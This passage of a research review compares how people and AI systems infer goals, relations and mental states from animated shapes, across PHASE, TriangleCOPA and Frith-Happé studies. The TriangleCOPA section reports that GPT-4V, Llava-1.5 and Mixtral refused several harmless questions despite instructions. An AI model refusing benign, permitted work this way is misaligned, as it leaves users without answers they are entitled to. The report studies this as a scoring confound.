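| Actor Relation Graph | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Two-level LSTM | 0.41 | 0.77 |

SIMPLE could also use its hypotheses to predict motion. After watching the first five seconds of a clip, it predicted where everything would be over the next five with an average error of 3.84 units, compared with 7.02 and 7.08 for two networks built to predict paths. Because SIMPLE infers goals by predicting actions, it can reason both from motion to goals and from goals to motion, which GPT-4o could not reliably do.

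Ying and colleagues later gave the 100 test clips to 200 people, with 20 judging each clip. Participants chose one of 36 possible goals for each agent and rated the pair's relation as friendly, neutral or adversarial. Their average accuracy was 0.78 on goals and 0.89 on relations, compared with about 0.03 and 0.33 for guessing. These scores are lower than those from 2021 mainly because the earlier study scored the most common answer to each question, which hides the mistakes of a minority, while the later one averaged the accuracy of individual participants.

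Ying and colleagues also tested three alternatives to SIMPLE. SocialGNN is a neural network that learns from example clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, received each video with a description of the room and a list of possible goals. The third alternative, a planner without physics, ignores force and weight and reduces each moment to facts such as "the agent is touching the circle."

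SIMPLE had the highest overall accuracy of the four on both questions. Ying and colleagues sorted the clips into four types: agents collaborating, acting independently, competing over an object, or directly opposing each other. SIMPLE's accuracy on relations did not differ significantly from people's for any type, and its accuracy on goals differed significantly for only one. Some types contain few clips, though, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

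The planner without physics did well at recognising that independent agents had a neutral relation, but it identified only 35% of their goals. A viewer who sees two agents head for different circles can tell that they are not interacting, but not where each means to take its circle. The missing physics may not explain all of this failure, because reducing the clip to a list of facts also discards the exact paths.

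SIMPLE had two large advantages in these comparisons. It contains the same kind of planner and physics engine that produced the clips, so its assumptions about how agents behave are correct. It also receives the positions of the shapes as numbers, whereas Gemini had to find them in a video. SIMPLE's scores show that inverse planning works when the program has an accurate model of the agents and is given their exact positions. Its model may not be accurate for Heider and Simmel's film, because no planner or physics engine generated the movements in it.

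Netanyahu and colleagues checked whether the programmed agents behave plausibly. Three people steered the shapes through scenes matching the 100 test clips, and other participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely a human was to behave as the agents did. The human-controlled clips averaged 4.06 and the programmed ones 3.98. The agents may therefore resemble people playing the same game with the same assigned goals, but this is a narrow range of behaviour.

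### The tug-of-war clips

SIMPLE did worst when two agents competed over one object. In many of these clips, both agents hold the same circle and pull it towards different landmarks. SIMPLE identified 59% of the goals in the competing clips, while people identified 76%.

In the competing clips, the two agents and the circle move together, as they do when two friends carry something, so a system that relies on motion cues has difficulty telling competition from collaboration. SocialGNN got the relation right in none of these clips, often labelling the agents as collaborators, while SIMPLE got it right in 91% of them. Two agents with a shared destination would have moved the circle there fairly directly, so a simulation of collaboration does not match the jerky, conflicting motion on the screen.

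The same simulations are less useful for inferring what each agent wants. In one clip, two agents want to take a blue circle to different landmarks, and the green agent eventually steals it from the red one. SIMPLE correctly identified the red agent's goal. For the green agent, it assigned much of the probability to keeping the circle away from the yellow landmark, and some to other goals, such as the agent itself going to the red landmark. During the struggle, an agent that wants the circle elsewhere may pull in much the same direction as one that only wants to spoil the other's plan, so their simulated paths and likelihoods will be similar. People must be using something that SIMPLE lacks, perhaps a better memory of what happened before the struggle or an expectation that agents usually want things for themselves.

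There appear to be only about 11 competing clips, since SIMPLE's scores of 0.91 on relations and 0.59 on goals match 10 correct out of 11 and 13 correct out of 22. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy on goals runs from 0.41 to 0.77, so the gap between SIMPLE and people could be large or almost zero. SocialGNN's complete failure on relations is harder to explain by chance, but it may be due as much to how Ying and colleagues trained the network as to its reliance on cues. They extended it to predict goals as well as relations.

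### Recognition without simulation

The original SocialGNN did much better. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, built it to test whether people could recognise friends and enemies from visual information alone. The network turns each frame into a graph in which each agent or circle is a point, with its position, speed, angle and size, and two points are linked if their shapes are touching. It also receives the positions of the walls and landmarks. It combines the graphs over time and classifies the interaction as "friendly", "neutral" or "adversarial", without representing a goal or simulating an action.

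Malik and Isik trained SocialGNN on 300 of the other 400 PHASE clips at a time and tested it on the remaining 100. It predicted people's judgements more accurately than SIMPLE did. A similar network that received the same information without the graph did worse, even with an added list of which shapes were touching. SocialGNN also did worse without the links between agents and circles, so it relied on more complex cues than the distance between two agents. On the 100 clips with mostly new layouts, SIMPLE did better but needed thousands of times as much computing power.

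Malik and Isik's result seems to conflict with Ying and colleagues' finding that SIMPLE was clearly ahead. One reason is that Ying and colleagues measured accuracy against the goals and relations that the program had assigned, while Malik and Isik measured it against the most common answer from human viewers.

These standards can give different results for relations. Malik and Isik counted 296 clips in which neither agent had the goal of helping or hindering, and viewers called only 96 of them neutral, 80 friendly and 120 adversarial. The viewers were not necessarily wrong, because two agents that each want the blue circle on the green landmark will look like collaborators even though neither cares about the other's success. Netanyahu and colleagues count a shared goal as friendly and conflicting goals as adversarial. Under that definition, PHASE has 200 friendly, 108 neutral and 192 adversarial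 clips, very close to the viewers' totals of 198, 112 and 190. "Friendly" can therefore mean that one agent wants another to succeed or only that their goals are compatible, and viewers can often judge compatibility without considering what either agent wants for the other.

SocialGNN still receives exact positions as input. Garcia and Isik (2026) obtained a similar result from the videos themselves in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*. They began with V-JEPA 2.1, a model that learns from unlabelled video by prediction. They then collected 49,484 judgements from 245 people, who watched three short clips of everyday social interactions at a time and picked the odd one out. They used these judgements to adjust the model so that clips people considered similar had similar internal representations. None of these clips contained animated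 shapes.

Garcia and Isik next used the model's representations to train a simple classifier to sort 400 PHASE clips into the three relations, and tested it on the 100 held-out clips. Accuracy was 0.55 with the original V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.81 with the adjusted version. They report 0.76 for SocialGNN, 0.83 for SIMPLE and about 0.83 for average agreement among people. They call the result "zero-shot", meaning success on a task without training on it, but this applies only to the video model, because the classifier was trained on 400 labelled clips.

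The comparison with SIMPLE is also inexact. Garcia and Isik take SIMPLE's score of 0.83 from Netanyahu and colleagues, whose own table gives 0.88. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted video model runs from 0.72 to 0.87, so it includes 0.83 but ends just below 0.88. SIMPLE's score also comes from only 100 clips and is similarly uncertain, so the two models may be equally accurate or several points apart.

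Learned recognition also works on videos of real people, which SIMPLE could not attempt without a planner and a physics engine for human bodies. Malik and Isik trained SocialGNN on such videos, linking each person to whatever they were looking at, and it classified their interactions well above chance but far less accurately than people did. A conference abstract, *Relational gaze information predicts human behavior and neural responses*, reports that SocialGNN predicted people's ratings of other everyday videos about as well as leading vision and language models, despite being much smaller.

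### What equal accuracy leaves open

Accuracy on PHASE's three-way question about relations does not reveal the process behind an answer. Researchers can check this directly, as they cannot with chimpanzees, because they know how SIMPLE and SocialGNN work. SIMPLE simulates agents with goals and SocialGNN classifies patterns of contact and motion, yet each has outscored the other on some set of clips. A score of 0.8 from an unfamiliar system would therefore hardly help anyone tell whether it simulates goals or classifies patterns.

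Asking about goals separates the programs better. There are 36 options, and many differ only in where an agent means to take something. Learned systems have so far done much worse than SIMPLE on this question, but they have had few examples to learn from, since the 320 training clips contain on average only about 18 of each goal. SIMPLE does not need examples of goals because it has a built-in planner and physics engine. More training might close the gap. Newer vision-language models may also do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025 and had no training on PHASE.

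A system's mistakes could be more informative than its score, because a system that finds the same clips confusing as people do, and confuses the same goals, may be reasoning in a similar way. Ying and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the proportions of people who chose them. SIMPLE's correlation with people was 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations, while the other models' correlations were below 0.6.

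However, these correlations depend heavily on accuracy. Suppose 78 per cent of people chose the true goal in every clip and the rest split evenly between two others. A program that looked up the true goal and gave it a probability of 1 would have a correlation of 0.98 with people, although it would contain no information about their mistakes. Real judgements vary more from clip to clip, which would lower that figure, but SIMPLE's 0.82 may mostly reflect how often both it and people are right. A better test would use only clips that divide people, and the competing clips suggest that SIMPLE would do less well on those.

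Malik and Isik partly avoid this problem by testing what each model adds to the other. They compared which clips people judged alike with which clips each model treated alike. On the 100 held-out clips, the correlation with people was 0.51 for both SocialGNN and SIMPLE. After they removed what the models had in common, the correlations were still 0.34 for SocialGNN and 0.33 for SIMPLE. If people relied entirely on one of these methods, and the models captured it well, the other model should have added little. Malik and Isik conclude that people combine the two methods.

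Brain scans give this some support. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, scanned 25 people as they watched ten-second PHASE clips. They expected activity to resemble SocialGNN in a region that responds to visible interactions, and SIMPLE in a region that responds to thinking about other minds. But in both regions, each model explained some activity that the other did not. Activity resembled SocialGNN most in the early and middle parts of the clips, and increasingly resembled SIMPLE towards the end. This would make sense if people recognise an interaction first and work out the reasons later. However, the researchers had not planned the analysis over time, and the difference between the models was statistically significant only in the first region.

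The scans are weaker evidence that the brain runs simulations like SIMPLE's. They resembled SIMPLE's final probabilities for the three relations. The match was significantly worse when Malik and colleagues instead used the distances between the paths SIMPLE simulated and the observed paths, which are much more central to its method. They suggest that these distances represented the model poorly. But another process could produce similar probabilities without simulating anything.

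Ying and colleagues propose training a neural network to reproduce SIMPLE's answers directly, because SIMPLE is probably too slow to explain the rapid judgements people make while watching. The network would reproduce SIMPLE's mistakes as well as its successes, but it would not plan or simulate when shown a clip. Even a perfect match with human errors might therefore not show whether people simulate each new scene or have learned the usual results of such simulations.

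Unfamiliar scenes are a better test of whether a model simulates or relies on learned patterns. A program that simulates can account for a new wall immediately, while a network that relies on learned patterns may fail when the wall changes them. As expected, SocialGNN lost its lead over SIMPLE on the clips with mostly new layouts. But the adjusted video model reached 0.81 on those clips without simulating them, so either its learned patterns still work with new walls or the three-way question seldom depends on where the walls are.

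## Answering from familiar story patterns

SocialGNN learns patterns in how shapes move and touch. Narrative templates are larger patterns of characters and events. If people or AI models use these templates to answer questions about shapes, a correct answer may show only that the clip resembles a familiar story.

### The stories people see

Heider and Simmel's film is weak evidence that viewers impose stories on movement, because Heider had a story in mind when he planned it. He imagined two lovers or friends and a bully, which Gottschall describes as a loose frame with a setup, a conflict and a resolution that could support many plots. Viewers' accounts fit this description. Almost all viewers describe people in conflict, and most see the large triangle as a bully and the disc as timid, but they differ on how the characters are related and what they are fighting about. Gottschall, who has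 shown the film to many thousands of people in classes and lectures, mentions stories about love triangles, a man abusing his family, and a harmless oaf pestered by tiny invaders. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies lists prison breaks among the popular themes.

A narrative template would produce this mixture, since it fixes the roles but lets the viewer decide whether the two small shapes are lovers, siblings or cellmates. Mental-state inference would produce it too, because the movement shows that the large triangle chases the disc and the disc avoids it, but not how they know each other. Gordon (2025), in *Logical Abduction as a Computational Model of Narrative*, considers such details largely irrelevant to a story about two collaborators who thwart an antagonist.

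The reversed film is more informative. Gottschall expected to see his love story run backwards, but he saw a vicious pair harassing a stolid large triangle. He already knew the bully story and the shapes were the same, yet he dropped that story when the movement no longer fitted it. This is only one man's experience, and reversing the film also changes the visual cues, but it suggests that a familiar story does not simply override what a viewer sees.

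Researchers can also study viewers' stories using animations that nobody planned as stories. *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) used 30-second cartoons in which simple rules moved three to nine shapes. Ten observers wrote a short narrative for each cartoon. New observers then saw a cartoon with either one of its own narratives or one written for a different cartoon, and rated how well the two matched. Their ratings were much less accurate when there were more than three shapes, with the steepest drop between three and four. The same drop appeared when every narrative mentioned every shape.

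With three shapes, the narratives were detailed enough to help a stranger recognise the right cartoon, which would have been impossible if the writers had told the same stock story about every cartoon. The drop at four shapes is harder to interpret. Familiar stories of conflict may have about three main roles, or people may be unable to follow and remember more than three moving shapes.

Yun and Lu (2025), in *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes*, studied single events rather than whole stories. They used 27 clips, each two to six seconds long, of two moving triangles. People had made the clips by acting out words such as "hug", "herd" and "poke" on a touchscreen. When 114 students chose which of the 27 words best fit each clip, they gave several different answers for most clips.

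In a second study, 70 students watched three clips at a time and picked the odd one out, showing which clips they considered alike. Yun and Lu tried to predict these judgements from visual features, such as the triangles' speed and the distance between them, and from descriptions that 39 people had written. They turned the descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings.

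| Basis for predicting which clips people judged alike | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|
| Verbs in the descriptions | 0.41 |
| Verbs and adjectives | 0.40 |
| Whole descriptions | 0.35 |
| Visual features | 0.34 |
| Words the clips' makers had acted out | 0.14 |

Given how consistent the human judgements were, the best possible correlation was about 0.81. Verbs were the best simple predictor, but they left a great deal unexplained and were only slightly ahead of the visual features. The visual features also captured something different, because they still had a correlation of 0.35 with people's judgements after Yun and Lu removed everything the language-based predictors could explain.

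Yun and Lu's finding supports the claim that people group movements partly by the kind of action they see. Stories are built from such actions, and anyone who reads a description of a clip is told what they are instead of having to recognize them from movement. These results do not show that people use narrative templates, because each clip shows only a single interaction, which a verb can name, and not a plot. Showing a plot takes only a little longer. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, Ratajska and colleagues conveyed a range of plots with simple shapes in 13 to 23 seconds.

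### TriangleCOPA

TriangleCOPA is a set of 100 short animations, each with a written question and two possible answers. Maslan, Roemmele and Gordon made the animations by dragging shapes across a tablet (*An Integrated Evaluation of Perception, Interpretation, and Narration*, 2015). The characters and setting come from the 1944 film. An answer counts as correct if several human raters all chose it.

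Question 83 is about why the big triangle chases the circle in the clip discussed earlier, in which the circle pushes a small triangle. The correct answer begins, "The big triangle is angry that the circle pushed the small triangle". In the other answer, the big triangle and the circle are friends, and the big triangle wants to say hello.

Each item also lists the actions in logical notation, so a program can interpret a scene without recognising anything in a video. *Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior* (Gordon, 2016) identifies two drawbacks of the original film as a test for such programs. Extracting actions from the images took effort away from interpreting them, and the film had no agreed correct interpretation.

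Maslan and colleagues also wrote a short story for each clip. In the story for question 83, the circle is running from the police and pushes the small triangle out of its way. Other viewers might think the circle meant to attack the small triangle. The big triangle could be angry in either case, so a system can answer the question correctly without inferring what the circle wanted.

### A program with written rules

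Gordon's program answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly, where guessing would average 50. It uses abduction, which means searching for assumptions that would explain the observations. Gordon wrote 136 rules about actions, emotions and relationships, and 116 entries for how likely each kind of event or condition is in general. One rule is that a character who is angry at another may chase it. Under other rules, a chase may be a game of tag, an attempted robbery or an attempt to frighten someone.

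For question 83, the program's best explanation is that the circle wants to attack the small triangle, which the big triangle likes. Gordon assigned these probabilities by intuition:

| Part of the explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| The circle has a goal | 0.5 |
| The goal is an attack on the small triangle | 0.1 |
| An attacker approaches the victim | 0.3 |
| An attacker pushes the victim | 0.1 |
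| The big triangle likes the small triangle | 0.2 |
| Someone who likes the victim is angry at the attacker | 0.9 |
| Someone who is angry chases the person they are angry at | 0.2 |

Multiplying them gives 0.000054. The figure is tiny because it covers every part of the explanation, but it only has to be higher than the figures for other explanations.

The program attributes anger to a chasing shape only when that explanation is more probable than leaving the chase unexplained, which has a probability of 0.01. Here the explanation based on liking and anger has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036, so the program chooses it. The attack that explains the anger doesn't lower this figure because it has already been counted in explaining the push. Without the push, the program would have to assume an attack just to explain the anger. That would multiply 0.036 by 0.1 and give 0.0036, so the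 program would leave the chase unexplained. The method therefore favours explanations in which one assumption accounts for several events, and these tend to look like connected stories.

Gordon wrote the rules to answer these questions, so the score is little evidence of how the program would handle new scenes. He acknowledges this and finds the nine failures more interesting. Seven involve how characters feel after an event. In one, a small triangle and a circle are hugging when a big triangle pulls the small triangle away, and the question is how the separated pair feel. The program infers the causes of actions, but the pair's unhappiness comes after the last action and does not explain any of them.

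Gordon later used the same approach on the original film, with 76 recognisable actions and 81 rules. The program's interpretation was close to the one most viewers give. He notes that he designed the rules for this film and that they would not produce humanlike interpretations of any other.

The program's explanations include goals, likes and anger, so in one sense it clearly attributes mental states. But its explanation of question 83 would stay the same under two of the changes suggested earlier for separating mental-state inference from narrative templates. The rule about anger requires an attack on someone the character likes, but not that the character knows about the attack. If the big triangle were shut in a windowless house during the push, this rule would still make it angry. The rules in this explanation also ignore the order of events, so the big triangle could be angry about a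 push that had not happened yet.

Gordon could fix both problems by adding conditions, and some of his other rules cover seeing and hearing. But he would have to write a condition into each rule that needed one. SIMPLE, the inverse-planning program, works out what each agent can see from the positions of the agents and walls, so it needs no separate rule for a closed house.

### What the wording gives away

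An even simpler program can answer many TriangleCOPA questions. *Affinity-based Interpretation of Triangle Social Scenarios* (Kalluri and Gervás, 2017) describes a program that has a list of actions and feelings, with estimates of how likely each is between characters whose relationship is pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. The program uses the actions in a scene to estimate how well each pair of characters gets on, then picks the answer that best fits that estimate.

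Kalluri and Gervás left out 9 items with only one character and 11 that contain a negation. Of the remaining 80, the program answered 59 correctly and 8 incorrectly, and could not choose an answer for 13. Guessing on those 13 would have brought its score to about 82 per cent on average. In one item, a small triangle kisses a big one, and the program must choose love or hate as the reason. To get this right, it needs only the information that kissing and love are both pleasant.

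The program cannot choose between two answers that are about equally unpleasant, as when a triangle sees a circle and starts shaking, and the possible answers are that it is scared or upset. It also struggles when one character's feelings depend on what happens to another. In one scene, a circle snatches a little triangle that is out walking with a big one. The program infers that the big triangle gets on with the little one and that the circle does not, but it cannot determine whether the big triangle is upset. Anyone who knows a kidnapping story could easily answer this question.

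A large share of the items in the written version can be answered without a story pattern or any reasoning about what a character knows. Whoever wrote the description has already interpreted much of the movement by choosing words such as "kisses", "argues" or "pushes". The question also identifies the event that needs explaining, which a viewer of the animation would have to find.

### The same questions in words and pictures

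In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on the TriangleCOPA Benchmark*, Chemburkar, Feng and Gordon (2024) tested two vision-language models, OpenAI's GPT-4V and the freely downloadable Llava-1.5, and four text-only language models. The basic prompt gave each model the written scene, the question and the two answers. A second prompt also told the models to treat the shapes as people. A third, for the two vision-language models, kept that instruction but replaced the written scene and question with video frames.

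| Correct answers out of 100 | Words, basic prompt | Words, told to treat shapes as people | Frames, told to treat shapes as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 90 | 100 | 64 |
| Llava-1.5 | 88 | 87 | 53 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84 | 98 | Text only |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 83 | Text only |
| Gemma Instruct 7B | 78 | 77 | Text only |
| Gemma 7B | 67 | 68 | Text only |

GPT-4V's improvement from 90 to 100 may have little to do with understanding the scenes. Chemburkar and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and GPT-4V, Llava-1.5 and Mixtral refused several questions under the basic prompt, despite its instructions meant to prevent this. They do not report how many, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer refusals rather than better answers. The richer prompt also told GPT-4V to see the shapes as people, much as Heider and Simmel told their second group of viewers. Its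 perfect score does not show that it would do so without being told.

The TriangleCOPA questions may also have been in the models' training data. They have been publicly available online for years, and Chemburkar and colleagues could not rule this out. But the frames version used the same pairs of answers, so a model that had memorised which answer in each pair was correct could have scored close to 100 without using the pictures. GPT-4V scored 64, which makes this kind of memorisation unlikely. It could still have memorised the answers in a way that worked only when it was given the question too.

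GPT-4V's score of 64 is only slightly better than guessing, and Llava-1.5's 53 is consistent with pure guessing. A model that could answer 28 of the questions and guessed on the other 72 would get 64 right on average. GPT-4V's extra correct answers may not have come from the pictures, because some answers may sound more plausible than their alternatives even without them. Chemburkar and colleagues did not test the models on the answers alone.

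These results come from older models. No one appears to have published a rerun with models from 2025 or 2026, and the publication list on Gordon's home page, *Andrew S. Gordon*, which may be incomplete, includes no later TriangleCOPA evaluation. Newer models might do much better on the frames. In an informal 2026 test, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems, though Google's Gemini models did not. Other recent studies used different animations. Ying and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on PHASE, and Zhang and colleagues gave newer models still images from the Frith-Happé clips.

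### From the gap to templates

The difference between GPT-4V's two scores, 100 and 64, might seem to show that it answered the written questions from narrative templates. The argument would go like this:

1. GPT-4V answered every question correctly from words, but only 64 from frames.
2. The words and the frames present the same events, so both versions require the same inference about motives.
3. A system that can infer motives from behaviour should be able to do so whether it reads about the behaviour or sees it.
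4. GPT-4V could not do so reliably from frames, so it was not inferring motives when it answered from words.
5. The words name actions such as pushing and chasing, and these names are enough to identify a familiar story.
6. GPT-4V therefore answered the written questions from narrative templates.

The second premise is not quite true of this experiment, because the frames version left out the question as well as the description. The model therefore had to work out which event the answers were about. In one item, the choice is between "The triangle is upset" and "The triangle is cold", but without the question, the model isn't told to explain why the triangle shook. Frames taken at regular intervals may also miss a brief event, such as a push, or fail to show that a triangle is shaking.

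The third premise has a more serious problem, because a system cannot infer a motive from behaviour it did not perceive. SIMPLE, for example, could not process raw video. When Chemburkar and colleagues asked GPT-4V and Llava-1.5 basic questions about where the shapes were relative to each other and the box, both models struggled. A model that cannot tell whether the circle is inside the box will often answer incorrectly whether it uses mental-state inference or templates. Poor vision is therefore enough to explain the gap, so the gap is little evidence for either explanation over the other.

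The last step also leaves out simpler explanations. Kalluri and Gervás's program answered most of its questions from word associations, without using any story. GPT-4V may have answered some items from similar associations, others from templates, and the rest by inferring mental states.

A fairer comparison would describe only the shapes' positions and movements, without verbs such as "pushes" and "chases". The model would then have to recognise the actions itself, though it would not need to interpret images. If its score dropped sharply but it could still answer simple questions about where the shapes were, that would suggest it had relied on the verbs. Testers could also change what the big triangle could see, much as they have altered false-belief stories that models may have memorised.

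### Scripts that include motives

Even if GPT-4V did use templates, this alone would not set it apart from people. Gordon's example is the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn". Readers who take it as a story imagine that a baby has died. In a newspaper's classified section, the same words would more likely mean that the baby's feet had grown too fast. People choose a different explanation when they expect a story, and telling a model to treat triangles as people may have a similar effect.

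Someone who uses a template may also be attributing mental states. Most of Gordon's rules explain what a character does, often by what it wants or feels, so his program can apply its version of the angry-protector story only by assuming that one triangle likes another. Knowing that people get angry when someone hurts their friends is part of understanding other minds, and nobody works this out again each time. Such stored knowledge could be part of inferring mental states rather than an alternative to it.

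A viewer who uses the familiar angry-protector story to help infer a mental state would give it up if the big triangle could not have seen the push. A viewer who would keep the story even then is calling the big triangle angry simply because protectors in such stories usually are. Both would answer question 83 correctly, as GPT-4V did when it read a description of the scene.

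## Recognising visual cues without attributing a mind

A model that reads question 83 is told in words that one shape pushes another, whereas a viewer of the Frith-Happé animations has to describe two moving triangles without that help. Even so, a model could describe the animations passably just by recognising visual cues, without attributing minds to the triangles. Zhang and colleagues gave the animations to nine vision-language models, and their control experiments are the most direct evidence so far on whether such models rely on these cues.

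### Nine models and twelve clips

The nine models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.3, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus. All nine also took the Director Task, which tests visual perspective-taking.

The models saw each animation as a single image, not as video. For each of the twelve clips, Zhang and colleagues took sixteen frames at equal intervals, numbered them in order and tiled them in a four-by-four grid. The clips lasted about twenty seconds, so consecutive frames were more than a second apart. The prompt asked what happens in the animation and contained no mental-state words. Each model described each clip three times.

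Three cheaper AI models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B) then scored every description for intentionality and appropriateness. Like the original human raters, these judges knew each clip's condition and script. They did not know which model had written each description.

| Condition | Mean intentionality | Mean appropriateness | Distance from typical adults | Distance from autistic adults |
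|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental interaction | 2.31 | 0.94 | 2.13 | 0.73 |
| Goal-directed interaction | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random movement | 0.92 | 2.57 | 0.88 | 1.08 |

The distances are straight-line distances between group means, with the intentionality and appropriateness scores as coordinates. On the mental-interaction clips, the models' mean was 1.99 below that of typical adults for intentionality and 0.76 below for appropriateness, so the distance is √(1.99² + 0.76²) = 2.13. According to the abstract, the models were "more than three times closer" to the autistic mean than to the typical one, but the table's figures give a ratio of about 2.9.

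Judging from the reported distances, typical adults averaged about 2.4 for intentionality on the goal-directed clips and 0.5 on the random ones. The models scored two points below the human mean on the mental clips, less than half a point below it on the goal-directed clips, and slightly above it on the random ones. They described a triangle coaxing its partner in much the same terms as a triangle chasing it. Their median intentionality score was 2 on both the mental and the goal-directed clips, the level for a deliberate act together with another.

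The models' scores on the mental clips varied widely. Grok 4.3 averaged 1.00 for intentionality and 0.17 for appropriateness, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only slightly higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 3.08 and 1.42, closely followed by GPT-5.5. All nine models scored lower than the typical adults on both measures, and their scores were closer to those of the autistic adults.

A model can be closer to one human group than to the other without resembling either. Grok 4.3 was 1.93 away from the autistic mean, which is further than the two human groups were from each other. Zhang and colleagues use the groups only as reference points, not to diagnose the models.

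Averaging also makes the models look closer to the typical adults on the goal-directed clips than most of them are. The panel's mean profile was 0.51 from the typical adults, but eight of the nine models were further away, and Grok 4.3 was 1.65 away. Some models scored too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled out in the mean. Seven of the nine were still nearer to the typical adults than to the autistic adults.

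### Reversed clips and single frames

Low scores do not reveal how the models arrived at their descriptions. For that, Zhang and colleagues ran two further experiments on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. In one, they reversed the order of the sixteen frames, so that the frame numbered 1 was really the last, and did not tell the models. In the other, they showed a single frame from the middle of the clip and told the models that it came from a short silent animation. Each cell in this table gives intentionality first and appropriateness second:

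| Condition | Frames in order | Frames reversed | Single frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental interaction | 2.65, 1.08 | 2.56, 1.06 | 1.96, 0.73 |
| Goal-directed interaction | 1.96, 1.83 | 1.96, 1.67 | 1.98, 1.25 |
| Random movement | 0.98, 2.19 | 0.81, 2.35 | 1.48, 1.00 |

Reversing the frames made almost no difference on the mental clips. The intentionality score fell by only 0.09, too little to interpret because each model described each reversed clip only once. The four models' published individual scores on the clips in their original order average 2.44 and 0.96, not 2.65 and 1.08, presumably because Zhang and colleagues combined the judges' scores differently. These differences are larger than the effect of reversing the frames.

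Describing a clip the same way when it is played forwards and backwards suggests cue recognition, because many visual cues are the same in both directions. In one clip, the big triangle coaxes the little one out of an enclosure. When the clip is played backwards, the triangles are just as close together and touch just as often, and the little one spends just as long inside. A model that relies only on these features would describe both versions the same way.

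A viewer who infers mental states has good reason to describe the reversed clip differently. In the original, the little triangle starts inside and ends up outside, so a viewer may conclude that it was reluctant to leave and that the big triangle persuaded it. In the reversed clip, it starts outside and ends up inside, so perhaps the big triangle lured or drove it in. Each triangle would then have a different goal and must have thought differently about the other.

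With single frames, the models' intentionality score on the mental clips fell only from 2.65 to 1.96. Zhang and colleagues also suggest, therefore, that a large part of the score came from things visible in one still, such as the enclosure and the triangles' positions.

The other conditions suggest a simpler explanation. With a single frame, the models scored 1.96 on mental clips and 1.98 on goal-directed ones, so the still did not help them tell coaxing from chasing. They may have given a default description, such as "two triangles interact", for almost any still with two triangles in it. That would also explain why intentionality on the random clips rose from 0.98 to 1.48. A still of two triangles drifting past each other can look like a still of two triangles meeting, with no information in the frame to correct that impression.

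Showing the models sixteen frames instead of one raised their intentionality scores by about 0.7 on the mental clips and lowered them by 0.5 on the random clips, which widened the gap between the two conditions from 0.48 to 1.67. The models evidently used some of the movement, or at least the change from frame to frame, but whether the frames ran forwards or backwards hardly affected their scores.

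### What people do with a reversed film

People also see intentions in reversed movement. Nearly all the viewers of Heider and Simmel's reversed film described human actions, as they were instructed to. Gottschall reports in The Psychologist that people still see stories in the reversed film, even though nobody can have planned a plot for it.

Viewers described the action differently when the film was played in reverse. In the forward film, the large triangle darts towards the disc in the house, and the disc moves to another corner just before the triangle arrives. In the main experiment, 95 per cent of viewers said that the triangle was chasing the disc. In the reversed film, the disc moves first. Only four viewers of that version mentioned the scene, but three of them said the disc started the action by trying to catch the triangle, drive it out or keep it in. Heider and Simmel concluded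 that viewers tend to see whichever shape moves first as the cause.

Viewers attribute some events to the same cause whether the film runs forward or backward. Where the large triangle pushes the door shut in the original film, viewers of the reversed film see the triangle pull the door open. They still see the triangle as the one acting because it moves by itself elsewhere in the film and the door never does.

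Suppose someone watches the reversed film and says that the large triangle is luring the other two shapes into its house. This describes a deliberate act meant to influence others, so it would get a high intentionality score on the Frith-Happé scale, as would a good description of the forward film. People might therefore get similar mean scores on reversed and normal clips while telling quite different stories. We could not conclude from the similar scores that they had ignored the order of events.

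The stable intentionality score is therefore very weak evidence for cue recognition, because both explanations predict it. The appropriateness score is more useful, provided the judges scored descriptions of the reversed clips against the original scripts. They presumably did, since Zhang and colleagues kept the scoring the same. An observer who follows the order of events should then lose marks. For example, someone who says that the big triangle lures the little one into the enclosure has understood the reversed clip, but that description doesn't fit a script about coaxing it out.

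Reversing the clips barely changed the models' mean score, which went from 1.08 to 1.06 out of 3. The score had little room to fall, because a mean of 1.08 implies that most of the descriptions already missed the point of the clip, but it could still have dropped by a whole point. Whatever earned the models their marks was therefore still present after reversal. A vague description, such as one triangle trying to interact with another near a box, might get partial credit in both directions.

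The other two conditions are broadly similar. In the random clips, two triangles bounce around like billiard balls and look equally aimless backwards, so appropriateness should not change. Among the goal-directed clips, a dance or a fight probably looks much the same in reverse, but a reversed chase puts the pursuer in front. Appropriateness on these clips fell from 1.83 to 1.67. A drop is expected if the models responded to the order, but with four models describing four clips once each, it could easily be chance.

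Comparing the descriptions directly would reveal more than the scores do. People who did not know whether a model had seen the forward or the reversed clip could read its description and judge which clip it fitted better. If they could not tell, that would be good evidence that the model had ignored the order of events. Even if they could, the model might still be relying on a visual cue, such as the rule that whatever moves first is the attacker.

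### Whether the models saw the movement

All of this assumes that the models could recover the movement from sixteen small pictures. The main evidence for this is a preliminary check with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts video directly. Zhang and colleagues gave it three clips, one from each condition, as video and as still images in eight formats. They measured how closely each format's scores matched the video's. The four-by-four grid reached 85.8 per cent similarity and used about an eighth as much input as the video.

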